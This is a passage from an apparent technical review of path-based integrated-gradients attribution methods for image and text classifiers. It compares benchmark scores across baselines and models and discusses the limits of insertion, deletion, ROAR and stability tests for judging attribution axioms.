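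In 2024, Singhi and Kumari, who had not proposed any of the paths themselves, tested the straight, blurred and guided paths on ten ImageNet networks, using the 33,000 to 39,000 photographs that each network classified correctly. In early trials, the Guided IG maps looked starkly different depending on whether a graphics card or an ordinary processor computed them. Near-ties between features are a likely cause, because the two kinds of hardware can round numbers differently.

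### Do the gains survive a change of baseline or model?

Most comparisons start the straight path from a black image, although the axioms don't require that choice. Zhuo and Ge note that there is no consensus on the best baseline. Kim and colleagues repeated their DiffID test with 500 ImageNet photographs and three baselines.

| Path | Black | Average colour | Blurred copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
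| Guided IG | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral IG | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

They conclude that Spectral IG is robust to the choice of baseline. Their results also show that a better baseline can replace most of the benefit of a new path. Spectral IG leads the straight path by 0.189 with a black baseline but by only 0.010 with a blurred copy of the input as the baseline, where the straight path also beats Guided IG. With the blurred baseline, the straight path scores close to the 0.312 that Blur IG gets in the main comparison, and unlike Blur IG, it satisfies symmetry preservation and NDP.

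In the 2021 results, Guided IG's lead similarly shrinks when two random baselines replace the black one. Unanchored Guided IG's AUC lead on ImageNet with Inception falls from 0.057 to 0.033. On the retina scans, the lead of the version with 20 anchors falls from 0.030 to 0.001.

The gains also depend on the kind of data. Kim and colleagues tested four combinations of language models and text collections. Blur IG scored below the straight path in all four, and Spectral IG with its default setting scored below it in three. They say this is because the strongest patterns in a table of word vectors don't usually correspond to coarse meaning.

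The choice of output matters as much as the path. Spectral IG averages 0.405 on DiffID across the nine image settings when it explains the class probability. When it explains the network's raw score for the class, the average falls by 0.129 to about 0.276, which is below the straight path's average of 0.288 when explaining the class probability.

The effect of Spectral IG's setting $\omega$, which makes the path straight at $\omega = 1$, is harder to explain. On the pet photographs with ResNet18, raising $\omega$ from 0.5 to 0.6 cuts DiffID from 0.518 to 0.363. Kim and colleagues suggest that the path has become too much like the straight one, but that doesn't explain why it scores lower than the straight path, which gets 0.379.

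### Steps and run time

Kim and colleagues gave most paths 200 steps, but gave the adversarial path 15 iterations, following its published settings. On their hardware, an explanation took about 1.05 seconds with the straight path and 1.21 seconds with Spectral IG. Zhang and colleagues' path needed about 2,040 steps and took 12 seconds. Times depend heavily on the set-up. For example, Murphy and Shrestha report 0.165 seconds for a straight path with 50 steps, and about 1.1 seconds for their own method because it evaluates ten random samples at each step.

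The number of steps also affects what the scores measure. Swain and Singhi found that the sum of Guided IG's computed credits was far from the change in output, even with 128 samples. A test with 200 steps may therefore be scoring a rough approximation, whose credits could differ noticeably from the exact ones that the axioms describe.

### Can a test separate a bad method from a bad model?

Sundararajan and colleagues argued in 2017 that experiments can't separate an attribution method's errors from the network's own behaviour. Suppose a test removes the pixels with the most credit and the network's output hardly changes. The method may have credited the wrong pixels, but the network may also have reacted to the holes in the picture, which are unlike anything in its training data, or it may rely on evidence that no person would expect. Measuring a heat map's overlap with the object has the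 same problem. If a network recognises a house finch by the bird feeder beside it, an accurate heat map highlights the feeder and gets a low AUC.

Comparing several methods on the same network makes its faults affect them all equally only if altering the pictures has the same side effects for every method. Blur IG's advantage in tests that blur suggests that it doesn't. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues more generally that insertion and deletion rankings are highly sensitive to what replaces the removed pixels. Kim and colleagues hope that subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score cancels such distortions, but this works only if the distortions affect both scores equally.

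Another reply is to retrain the network on the altered pictures, so that missing pixels are no longer unlike its training data. Spectral IG gets the best result on this test, called ROAR (remove and retrain), on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The retrained network's accuracy is about 30 per cent after half the pixels are removed. But retraining produces a new network, which may learn to use evidence that the original ignored. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, also reports that ROAR and most tests without retraining rank methods differently depending on whether the most or the least important pixels are removed first.

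Simple artificial functions avoid the bad-model problem, because we know exactly what they do. Murphy and Shrestha move a small bump in a function's output around a circle and explain the output at a fixed input far from the bump. The straight path's credits change substantially when the bump crosses the line from the baseline to the input. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether the user wants to know how the function behaves near the input, which the bump doesn't affect, or how the output changes along the line, which it does.

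Interactions between features also complicate Sensitivity-n. In $x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$, removing either feature lowers the output by 1, so predicting both removals would require credits of 1 and 1, but completeness requires the credits to add up to 1. A low score can therefore reflect interactions in the model that no complete method could describe with one number per feature.

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) measures how useful explanations are to people in practice, and finds that deletion, insertion and a third faithfulness score all predict this poorly. On ImageNet, the source of most of the scores above, none of the attribution methods it tested helped people.

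### What do the scores say about axioms?

None of these tests checks linearity, symmetry preservation or scale invariance. Testing linearity would require credits for two models and for their sum. Testing symmetry preservation would require a model with two interchangeable features, and testing scale invariance would require the same input in different units. The benchmarks evaluate explanations of one trained network at a time, with every picture in the same units.

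Insertion and deletion can't detect most violations, because they use only the order of the credits. For $2x_1x_2 + x_1 + 2x_2$ at $(1,1)$, the earlier example of lost linearity, the straight path gives $(2,3)$ and Guided IG gives $(1,4)$. Both rank feature 2 first, so insertion takes the output from 0 to 2 to 5 in both cases, and the scores are identical. Doubling every credit would violate completeness but leave these scores unchanged.

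For $x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$, the output stays at 0 after the first feature returns and reaches 1 after the second, whichever order they return in. Credits of $(1/2,1/2)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ therefore all get the same score, although only $(1/2,1/2)$ preserves symmetry.

Stability tests change the input slightly and measure how much the credits change. They could detect the jumps in Guided IG's credits near ties, a weakness that follows from its model-dependent path. Murphy and Shrestha run such a test on tabular data, and Martino and Tschiatschek run one on images. Each pair compares its own method with the straight path, but not with Guided IG.
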